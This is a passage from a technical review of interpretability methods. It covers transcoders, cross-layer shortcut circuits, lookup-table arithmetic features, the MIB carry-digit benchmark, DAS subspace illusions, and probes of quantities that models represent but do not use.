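Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss. Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation in a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalises $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$, which is proportional to the full penalty on average. In effect, this nudges the input in a random direction and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. In the absolute-value experiment, the extra term removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated.

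Olah doesn't present this as a finished solution. A transcoder could match the Jacobian in an unintended way, using features with large weights but very negative offsets. Such features are barely active, so an ordinary L1 penalty hardly affects them, yet they change the Jacobian a great deal. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will contain one strong response for that feature and about nine weak ones for unrelated features, and a good dictionary should leave out the weak ones.

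### Jacobian alignment in trained language models

For a transcoder, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features:

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

A sparse transcoder's alignment is limited because each active feature contributes a single direction of response. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, and one public transcoder for its layer 22 has about 47 active features per token. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, the highest possible alignment would be $\sqrt{47/2560} \approx 0.14$. The limit is higher in practice because real MLPs respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

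On 64 passages of web text, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for this transcoder. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. As a benchmark, they also kept only the model's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models they tested, this scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, and a perfect sparse approximation would have scored only slightly higher than that. A score of 0.3 is therefore better than it looks, but nearly all of it comes from features that the MLP already had as neurons.

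The other features may still be useful despite the value of 0.05. The Jacobian covers only very small changes, and a feature can be active on the right inputs and write the right vector but have the wrong slope, as the feature for $p$ does in the example above. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions in this comparison. But given their result, there is little reason to assume that the MLP responds to the inputs that an attribution graph shows for a feature without a matching neuron.

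Larger dictionaries may make the problem worse. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the alignment of transcoders of several sizes in the 18-layer research model from the circuit-tracing work. Alignment appeared to fall as the transcoders grew. They describe their results as preliminary and incomplete, but this trend would be expected if larger dictionaries used some of their extra features to memorise common inputs.

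### A language model with known features

Jacobians show whether a transcoder responds like the layer, but not whether it has found the right parts, because an ordinary MLP has no agreed list of parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model that does. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After the ReLU in each MLP, the model keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero:

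$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

The output is always a sum of a few columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, which Korznikov and colleagues call value vectors. They trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, including some with no limit on active neurons, and chose one with 8,192 neurons per layer and 8 active at a time.

This model's neurons are unusually easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss on text. In one example, the interpretable model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and 11 neurons are enough to preserve 95% of that word's probability.

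For the middle layer, an SAE learned to reconstruct the MLP's output, and a transcoder learned to predict that output from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 features with 8 active, the same numbers as the MLP. The cosine similarity between each true value vector and the closest dictionary vector averaged 0.709 for the transcoder's output vectors, 0.465 for the SAE's decoder and 0.410 for the SAE's encoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24.

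This should have been an easy test for the SAE, because each output is a sum of 8 vectors from a list of 8,192, and the SAE could have learned that list as its dictionary. The SAE left only 3.8% of the variance unexplained, and the transcoder left 1%, but most of the SAE's vectors were poor matches for those in the list. In the earlier test with artificial activations, SAEs also explained much of the variance without recovering the underlying directions.

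The transcoder might have had an advantage because it had the same form as the MLP. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues allowed 4 or 16 active features instead of 8, and tried two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch rather than the number on each token. Matryoshka dictionaries are nested, so a small part of the dictionary must also work on its own. The researchers trained each variant from three random starting points. The transcoder did better than the SAE in every case, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with 4 active features and 0.701 against 0.411 with BatchTopK. The SAE never exceeded 0.469 in any of these runs.

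The experiment is good evidence that training on the computation recovers more of the mechanism than training on the output alone, but it doesn't show that transcoders are faithful. An average of 0.709 could mean that most matches are mediocre, or that the transcoder recovered about 60% of the vectors perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary MLPs are also harder to copy because they can have more than 8 active neurons at once. The model is too small to support any conclusions about arithmetic, and its authors expect it to lack features for abstract reasoning.

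An SAE can also preserve a model's behaviour without isolating a quantity that the model uses. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer network without MLPs that learns to retrieve facts such as who lives in which city. The network labels each fact with an address, which is approximately the sum of a vector for the person or thing and a vector for the relation. Changing the address makes the network retrieve a different fact. SAE reconstructions preserve task accuracy, but no clean individual feature represents the complete address. This is a failure only if one expects a feature for every pairing of a person or thing with a relation. If the address is a sum, separate features for its two parts would describe it better.

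### Shortcuts across several layers

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step between layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this in a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. Its four inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

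XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons: $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same two for $c$ and $d$. When $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of their two neurons has the value 1. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four values and subtracts 1, so it is active only when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. This happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

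The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them each recognise one of the four true cases and write the final answer directly, along with the intermediate values. The other four detect that one of the pairs is equal and cancel the corresponding outputs. Together, the eight features form a lookup table. In the transcoder's attribution graph, the answer comes straight from the inputs, but the real network can't produce the answer without the connection between its layers. Separate transcoders for the two layers found the correct steps.

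The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features have a total length of 2. For $n$ layers, these lengths are $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$. Once a tanh penalty has levelled off, writing to more layers barely increases it.

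The toy model has only 16 inputs, so a table covering them is unusually small. To look for the same tendency in real models, Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas the single-layer transcoders were about equally active in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they calculated how much each layer contributed to the most likely next word. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers when they used a public cross-layer transcoder, but it came from all layers about equally when they used single-layer transcoders.

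Lange and colleagues also compared single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the MIT software licence, in which "sublicense, and/or" precedes "sell". The single-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active in other texts, and suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, and its route from the words to the answer looked like pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, so the single-layer transcoders could have added a step that doesn't exist. But the verb features did change the model's output, so an account without them is at least incomplete.

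Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as tentative evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is ambiguous, because a feature that several layers really compute together wouldn't match a single neuron either.

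The most direct remedy would be to penalize each decoder vector separately. Lange and colleagues had not tested this, and a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

### Addition as a table of cases

In ordinary text, pairs of last digits such as 6 and 9 recur often, while any particular pair of long numbers is rare. Digit pairs therefore meet both conditions for a datapoint feature, repetition and sparsity. A transcoder could represent a smooth or periodic computation as a table of common pairs, and such a table would look like the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

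The earlier illustration of a transcoder with 100 features, one per digit pair, shows how the two mechanisms would differ. Suppose the MLP adds the angles of the points $x_a$ and $x_b$ for the two digits. With $d_k$ again the unit vector for digit $k$, the transcoder's feature for 6 and 9 could be

$$f = 10\,\text{ReLU}(d_6 \cdot x_a + d_9 \cdot x_b - 1.9)$$

Its activation is 1 for the pair 6 and 9. It is off for the other 99 pairs, because the closest of them give a sum of only 1.81.

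If the point for 6 is turned by 5° towards 7, the MLP's output also turns by 5°, from 180° (the digit 5) to 185°. The transcoder's output stays at 180° and becomes about 4% shorter, because the active feature can only write a multiple of one fixed vector and the feature for 7 and 9 is still off. For very small turns, the transcoder's output doesn't change at all. Its Jacobian therefore misses this part of the MLP's computation completely, even though the outputs agree on every real pair of digits.

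Lindsey, Chen and colleagues consider Haiku's lookup features an inefficient description. They propose an alternative in which each active unit multiplies the input by a matrix instead of writing a fixed vector. Rotating a point is a matrix multiplication, so a unit that is active when the second number ends in 9 could rotate the first number's point by 324°, wherever that point is. Ten such units could replace the 100 features in the example, and they would respond correctly when the first number's point is rotated by 5°.

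In the middle layer of Haiku, even the smallest mixture of these units had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, for the same number of active units. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures also had substantially higher Jacobian alignment. The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because a single unit can have a rank of up to 512 and so can do much more than one transcoder feature.

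### Evidence that the table is real

A lookup table is the right description if the MLP itself has memorised the digit pairs. The most direct test would be to repeat the 5° turn in the real model. If the MLP's output stays near the point for 5 and then switches to the point for 6, the model itself handles the digits as separate cases. If the output turns steadily, the table is a product of the dictionary. A partial plateau would suggest a mixture, such as neurons that apply a threshold to a wave.

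If a lookup feature matched a neuron, that would be strong evidence that the model uses a lookup table, because the neuron exists independently of the dictionary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that matched dictionary features were periodic and worked in groups, which favours a wave-based mechanism over a lookup table in their layer.

Based on Olah's two conditions, researchers could retrain the transcoder with one digit pair much rarer in the training text, or with a weaker sparsity penalty. A feature that the transcoder learned only because it reduces feature activity should then weaken or disappear, while one that reflects part of the model should be more likely to remain. For a cross-layer transcoder, it would also help to check whether single-layer transcoders find the same lookup features without extra intermediate steps.

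As a further check, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways of replacing MLPs with transcoders. The first replaces only one MLP. The second replaces all of them but gives each transcoder the original model's activations as input. The third replaces all of them and lets the errors of earlier transcoders reach the later ones. If the transcoders copied every MLP exactly, all three would give similar results.

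A table with high thresholds should do badly when errors accumulate. In the example above, shortening both input vectors by 5% switches off the feature for 6 and 9, whereas a layer that multiplies the two vectors would write an output about 10% shorter. Similar accuracy on addition under all three procedures would therefore be evidence against such a table. A large drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because small errors also add up in transcoders that use the right method. The transcoders should not have been trained on inputs that contain such errors, since they could learn to tolerate them without becoming more faithful.

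## The carry digit: sparse features against other methods

School addition uses a carry, which neither the helix nor the bag of heuristics needs. If a language model computes one, swapping the features that represent it should move a carried ten from one sum to another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this a public test in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares sparse autoencoders with several other ways of finding a given quantity in a model's activations.

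### Moving a carry from one sum to another

The benchmark's hypothesis is the school method. Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the ones digits of the two numbers, and $x_{10}$ and $y_{10}$ their tens digits. The carry $c$ is 1 if $x_1 + y_1$ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{last digit} = (x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10, \qquad \text{digits before it} = x_{10} + y_{10} + c$$

Suppose the base is 21+43=64 and the source is 27+45=72. The base has no carry, because 1+3=4, and the source has one, because 7+5=12. If we move only the carry from the source into the base, the tens digit becomes 2+4+1=7 and the ones digit stays 4. The patched model should output 74 instead of 64.

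The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs in which the model gets both original sums right. They intervene on the residual stream in every layer, at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the second number.

Half of the sources are random sums. The other half keep the operands' tens digits but always change the carry, as in the example above. A swap that does nothing is wrong on all of those pairs and right on about half of the random ones, where base and source happen to have the same carry, so it scores about 25% overall.

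### How the methods choose what to swap

The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector. Three other methods each start from a ready-made set of features and learn which ones to swap. The three sets are the individual entries of the residual stream, its principal components, and the features of public SAEs (Gemma Scope and Llama Scope). Mueller and colleagues call the individual entries neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons discussed in earlier sections.

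The selection uses a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature:

$$f' = f_{\text{base}} + m \odot (f_{\text{source}} - f_{\text{base}})$$

Training adjusts the mask until the patched model gives the predicted answers, and gradually pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. The carry labels are used to train the mask but not the SAE.

DAS, the method that located the sum in Llama's layer 18, uses the labels to build the directions themselves. Let $R$ again be the matrix of directions that it trains. If $y^*$ is the answer that the school method predicts for a pair, such as 74 above, the loss is

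$$L(R) = -\log p\,(y^* \mid \text{base prompt with the swapped activation})$$

For the carry, DAS learned 16 directions in one pass over about 30,000 pairs. DAS optimises almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that build their features without labels.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers and at the best layer.

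| What the method swaps | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, best | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| Selected entries | 33 | 43 | 47 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 32 | 44 | 37 | 56 |
| Selected SAE features | 32 | 44 | 38 | 55 |
| DAS subspace | 31 | 35 | 54 | 65 |

Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suspect that tokenization explains the difference, since Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Gemma also adds less accurately, getting 65% of sums right against Llama's 96%. In Llama, SAE features did about as well as principal components, slightly worse than single entries at the best layer, and clearly worse than DAS.

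### A tens digit that looks like a carry

Even Llama's modest scores may have little to do with a carry. In the example, both sums have tens digits of 2 and 4, so the 7 in 72 shows that there was a carry. A swap that copies this 7 also produces 74, so it passes the test without any carry variable. Mueller and colleagues think this happens in Llama's middle layers, where the swaps appear to work when the source differs in its carry. They report "a total failure" with random sources.

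Choosing the source problem at random separates the two explanations. For example, moving the carry from 57+36=93 into 21+43=64 should still change the answer to 74, but copying the tens digit changes it to 94.

The examples that Mueller and colleagues print allow an even cruder shortcut. One pairs the base 27+64=91 with the source 21+60=81. Without its carry, the base would also give 81, so a swap that copies the source's whole answer counts as a success. We can work out what such shortcuts would score if all digits were equally common and all the carry-changing pairs followed this pattern:

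| Effect of the swap | Carry-changing pairs | Random pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Copies the whole answer | 100% | under 1% | about 50% |
| Copies the digits before the last | 100% | about 7% | about 53% |
| Moves only the carry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAE features in Llama score at most 55%, which is close to what copying the leading digits would achieve. The best DAS score is higher, but a swap that worked on every carry-changing pair and did nothing on random pairs would score 75%, so a score of 65% is possible without a carry.

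Llama's addition has been easier to locate in other tests. The benchmark's other half tests methods for finding the attention heads, MLP layers and connections that matter for a task. On Llama's additions, the best methods found circuits whose average distance from the full model's behaviour rounded to 0.00, although large circuits dominate that average. DAS also works well in this model with a different hypothesis. In the experiments described above, swapping the total after layer 18 succeeded on 97% of pairs.

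Interchange interventions can find a carry in some networks. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) studied a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers. They matched the effects of swapping parts of the network to the effects of changing the carry in the school method of addition, and could then move carries accurately. The MIB results therefore probably mean that Llama has no separate carry at the places tested, as both the helix and the heuristics accounts would suggest, in which case the SAE did not miss one.

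### Later entries to the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues also raised the possibility that the carry exists in a form that linear directions cannot capture. Some evidence on this comes from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes two extensions of DAS by one team that use nonlinear functions during training. The team submitted only the simpler one for the carry in Llama. It averaged 53%, with a best layer of 65%, practically the same as DAS. The same method did help elsewhere, raising the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%.

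Higher scores from more flexible methods would need careful checking. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange accuracies above 80% in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing, when the map from activations to variables is nonlinear. The map performs the computation itself, a problem that does not arise with linear maps, so Arad and colleagues ask for additional controls on the nonlinear entries.

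Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, also learn a linear subspace, but their method requires a researcher to supply only a list of candidate answers and a rule for moving between them. For the carry in 21+43, the candidates are 64 and 74. The training target comes from the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the source input's two candidates, so the researcher doesn't need a table of correct answers after each swap.

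For arithmetic, they also penalise probability on answers outside the list of candidates. This would discourage the shortcut above, because with 57+36 as a random source, copying the leading digit gives 94, which is not a candidate. Over the whole benchmark, their method performs about as well as supervised alignment with the same data and training budget. It still assumes that a carry is a sensible variable to look for, since the two candidates are built on that assumption.

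### Can DAS find a subspace the model doesn't use?

DAS may find a subspace that works even though the model doesn't normally rely on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and describes how it can arise from two harmless directions.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $u$, is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but no later layer reads it. The second, $w$, is 0 on every addition prompt, but later layers would add ten to the answer if it were positive.

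Swapping $u$ has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping $w$ has no effect because base and source have the same value. DAS, however, can learn the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + v\,v^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The swap has turned the difference in $u$ into a change in $w$, so the model adds ten. This produces the answer the hypothesis predicted on every such pair, even though the model was not using a carry before the intervention. This can also happen in subspaces with more dimensions, such as the 16-dimensional one that DAS learned here, because extra directions that barely vary with the carry do not disrupt the effect.

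A defender of DAS can reply that directions that later layers ignore are not by themselves evidence of an illusion. Suppose instead that $w$ holds the carry, as −0.5 or 0.5, while $u$ holds an unused copy. The difference between base and source is then (2, 1). A swap along this direction moves the real carry, even though four-fifths of the direction's squared length lies in the ignored coordinate. Models often contain several copies of the same information, so a rule that rejected every such subspace would also reject correct explanations.

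We can distinguish the two cases by removing the ignored part and swapping only $w$. This has no effect in the illusion but still works in the second case. In a real model it can be hard to tell which directions later layers ignore, but other evidence helps. For the total in Llama's layer 18, some of that evidence came from the neurons that write to the DAS subspace.

One can also use a method with less freedom. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, build supervised features from simple averages. Applied to the carry, the feature would be

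$$u_{\text{carry}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{carry}] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

In the illusion above, $w$ has the same average with and without a carry, so this feature has no component along $w$ and cannot use it. But averages work only if a variable has roughly the same effect on the activation in every context.

The illusion argument strengthens the negative result for the carry. Illusions, which rely on unused directions, can only raise the DAS score, yet DAS still did badly on the random sources. A linear carry variable at the tested positions is therefore unlikely. The carry could still be spread over several positions or layers, since each swap changed only one.

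### Whether the test is fair to sparse autoencoders

The SAE's reconstruction error puts it at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues swap features, then add back the base prompt's error to keep the rest of the activation intact. If that error contains information about the carry, the patched activation's features represent "carry" while its error represents "no carry". The other methods have no reconstruction error, so this problem affects only the SAE.

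Features that encode the carry and the last digit together would also score badly, even though they could be real parts of the computation. Suppose an SAE has lookup features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for adding a number that ends in 7 to one that ends in 5. Moving this feature into 21+43 would bring both the carry and a last digit of 2, so the model might answer 72, which the benchmark counts as a failure. The test measures whether the SAE separates the carry from the last digit, but a model that looks up both together need not separate them.

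The public SAEs were also trained on general text, where carries are so rare that a dictionary could gain little by representing them. Makelov and colleagues tested how much the training data matters, using a task without numbers in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Both general SAEs and SAEs trained on such sentences contained interpretable features for the task. Features from some of the SAEs trained on these sentences, including TopK SAEs, could be used to edit the names and their order about as well as supervised features. Training an SAE on additions would be the equivalent test for the carry.

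A better way of selecting features might also raise the SAE scores. Chang and colleagues selected principal components, which are unsupervised like SAE features, by matching effects instead of training a mask, and came within 3.5 points of DAS on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B.

These points make the carry a weak test of SAEs, but the SAEs also did worse than DAS on variables that the model clearly represents, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. At the best layer in Llama, DAS moved this position successfully in 91% of cases and SAE features in 65%. Selected entries of the residual stream reached 73%, and even swapping the whole vector reached 68%. The general finding that these SAE features are no better than the raw entries is therefore more reliable than the arithmetic scores.

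### Circuits made of neurons

The entries of the residual stream are a rather weak alternative to a dictionary, because nothing in a transformer's design makes any single entry represent a meaningful quantity. MLP neurons are more likely to have individual roles, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared these neurons with Llama Scope SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons or features by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones as a circuit $C$, and fixed the rest at their averages. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, averaged over the prompts, the circuit's faithfulness is

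$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that everything is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's full preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same score close to 0.

Earlier comparisons often treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons". Circuits made from the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when Arora and colleagues estimated effects with integrated gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity over several steps between two inputs. The gap closed with RelP, an estimate that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones fitted to the prompt and needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues ran both tests on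 the original model, and with RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on each.

Part of the apparent advantage of sparse features therefore came from which neurons were chosen and how they were ranked. The SAE circuits could also include their reconstruction error as an extra component, while neurons have no such error.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons do, using questions about state capitals as in the work on Haiku. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These formed six groups similar to Haiku's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label.

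These two comparisons test agreement and state capitals, not arithmetic, so they don't show that neurons describe addition as well as SAE features do. The 28 neurons in Llama's layer 18 are more direct evidence that a small set of neurons can be enough for much of the computation in one layer. MIB's carry scores add little here because its raw entries come from the residual stream, not from inside the MLPs.

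## Arithmetic quantities that can be read out but are not used

The carry tests mostly failed to find a step of the school method in Llama. Conversely, a network can contain the steps of a textbook formula but get its answer without using them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found this in small transformers that convert numbers to other bases.

### A digit in another base

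The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, counted from 0 at the right. It should output the digit that $N$ has at that position when written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down. In base 16, the number 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so it has two digits, both 15:

| $D$ | $B^D$ | $N/B^D$ | Rounded down | Answer (modulo 16) |
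|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 00 |

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, each from a different random start, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The training data included every test number and every test base, but none of the number-base pairs used in the test. The models got 99.83% of the test prompts right on average, and two of the three made no errors.

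Next, Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to predict each quantity in the formula from the residual stream. They scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains. For comparison, they also tried to predict the same quantities directly from the numbers $N$, $B$ and $D$.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$, $D$ directly |
|---|---|---|---|
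| $B^D$ | token for $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient, exact or rounded | token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities even appear in the same order as in the formula, so someone who saw only this table would conclude that the network computes the power, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder.

### The same probes on an untrained network

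Darade and Thorat then probed the same networks with their initial random weights. The intermediate quantities were already readable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. To measure what training added, they calculated how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score it closed:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}$$

This was 98% for $B^D$ at layer 0 and 89% for the answer at layer 9, but never more than about 33% for the quotient at the token for $D$. If the trained score there were 0.95, for example, the untrained score would have been about 0.93.

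A probe can read a quotient from a random network because random attention still brings information about $N$ and $B$ to the token for $D$, and random neurons respond to combinations of the inputs. The probe's weights on 384 numbers can then be fitted to the target. The comparison with $N$, $B$ and $D$ is too weak to reveal this because it has only three inputs to weight.

$B^D$ was even easier to probe because the probing prompts contained only ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of base and position. Random splitting put nearly all of these combinations in both the fitting and scoring data, so a probe could score well by learning a separate value for each one. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't show that the network computes powers.

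### What the output reads from the token for D

The quotient is most readable at the token for $D$, and the output positions can get information from that token only through attention. Blocking this attention in every layer lowered accuracy to 32%, roughly what guessing the position would give, since most numbers in the test have three or four possible positions. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it in layer 1 as well lowered accuracy to 35%.

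The output positions therefore receive most of the information they need before the quotient is most readable. But this timing doesn't show whether the model uses the quotient, because probes can already read it fairly well in the earliest layers.

The patching experiment is much more informative. An attention head compares a query at the reading position with a key at each earlier position, and copies the value from positions that match. In every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read for the token $D$ with those from a second prompt, the donor. They changed nothing else in the calculation. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of the three inputs.

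Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, which is 15. The donors below are made up to show what each hypothesis predicts:

| Change in the donor | Donor's rounded quotient | Answer if the output reads the quotient | Answer if it reads only $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ becomes 455 | 28 | 12 | 15 |
| $B$ becomes 10 | 25 | 9 | 15 |
| $D$ becomes 2 | 0 | 00 | 00 |

In the second row, the output positions would combine the donor's quotient with the original base and give 9, which is 25 modulo 16. This differs from both the original answer and the donor's answer of 5, so it would have shown up as a new kind of error.

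When the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the networks gave the original answer in 100% of cases. When it differed only in $D$, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases and never the original one. The swap can therefore change the answer, so a weak intervention does not explain why differences in $N$ and $B$ had no effect on it. The experiment counted only final answers, so it could have missed a small effect on the logits.

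### Where the three inputs meet

The model could still have brought $N$ and $B$ together somewhere else before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, blocking attention from one earlier token at a time. They kept a connection if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, then searched for the connections that fed it. The resulting circuits contained about 20% of the candidate connections, counted separately for each layer, and got 93.4% of test prompts right.

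In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the output positions by mostly separate paths and meet there. Of the 18 connections found in at least one of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three. Only three of 27 searches, run with different thresholds, found a connection between the tokens for $N$ and those for $B$, always in the same network and at the loosest setting. The search would miss any connection with a small effect, and the circuits' lower accuracy shows that they leave something out.

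Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the inputs. The network may well calculate a quotient at those positions, so the finding is only that the output does not use the quotient at the token for $D$. They suggest that this quotient could be a by-product of the transformer applying the same weights at every position. Weights that help the output positions combine $N$, $B$ and $D$ may do something similar at the token for $D$.

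The study also covered only linear probes and one route, and did not train a dictionary. Still, an SAE could easily contain a feature for an unused quantity like this quotient, because its training loss does not depend on what later layers use.

### A counting feature with no effect

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for SAE features. One of the paper's two-layer transformers generates arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator before its operands. To end an expression correctly, the network has to track how many operands are still missing. After "+", two are missing. A "×" next raises the number to three, and a "7" after that lowers it to two.

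An SAE trained on the first layer's output had a feature that was active exactly when one part was missing. Menon and colleagues held this feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum while the network completed four expressions that were missing 4, 1, 2 and 8 parts. The network wrote the correct number of parts every time.

This is weaker evidence than the base-digit result. Nothing Menon and colleagues did to the feature had any effect, so we can't tell whether the network ignores the count or gets it from other features that still had the right value. Features for parts of speech in a simple English grammar also had no visible effect. In response, they added a term to the SAE's loss that compares the network's output for a blend of two feature vectors with the same blend of the outputs for each vector separately. They report that this often produced features with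 a causal effect, but describe the work as preliminary.

### Features from networks that learned nothing

The untrained baseline is as useful for dictionaries as for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

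A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and each feature was scored by how well its description fitted new examples. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

A further control helps explain why. When Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. In an ordinary random network, a word such as "trainers" always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "active on the word 'trainers'" is an easy description to get right.

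The scores therefore did not capture a difference between the trained and random models. Features in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of words in trained models, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Some features in the trained models responded to many words and still matched their descriptions well.

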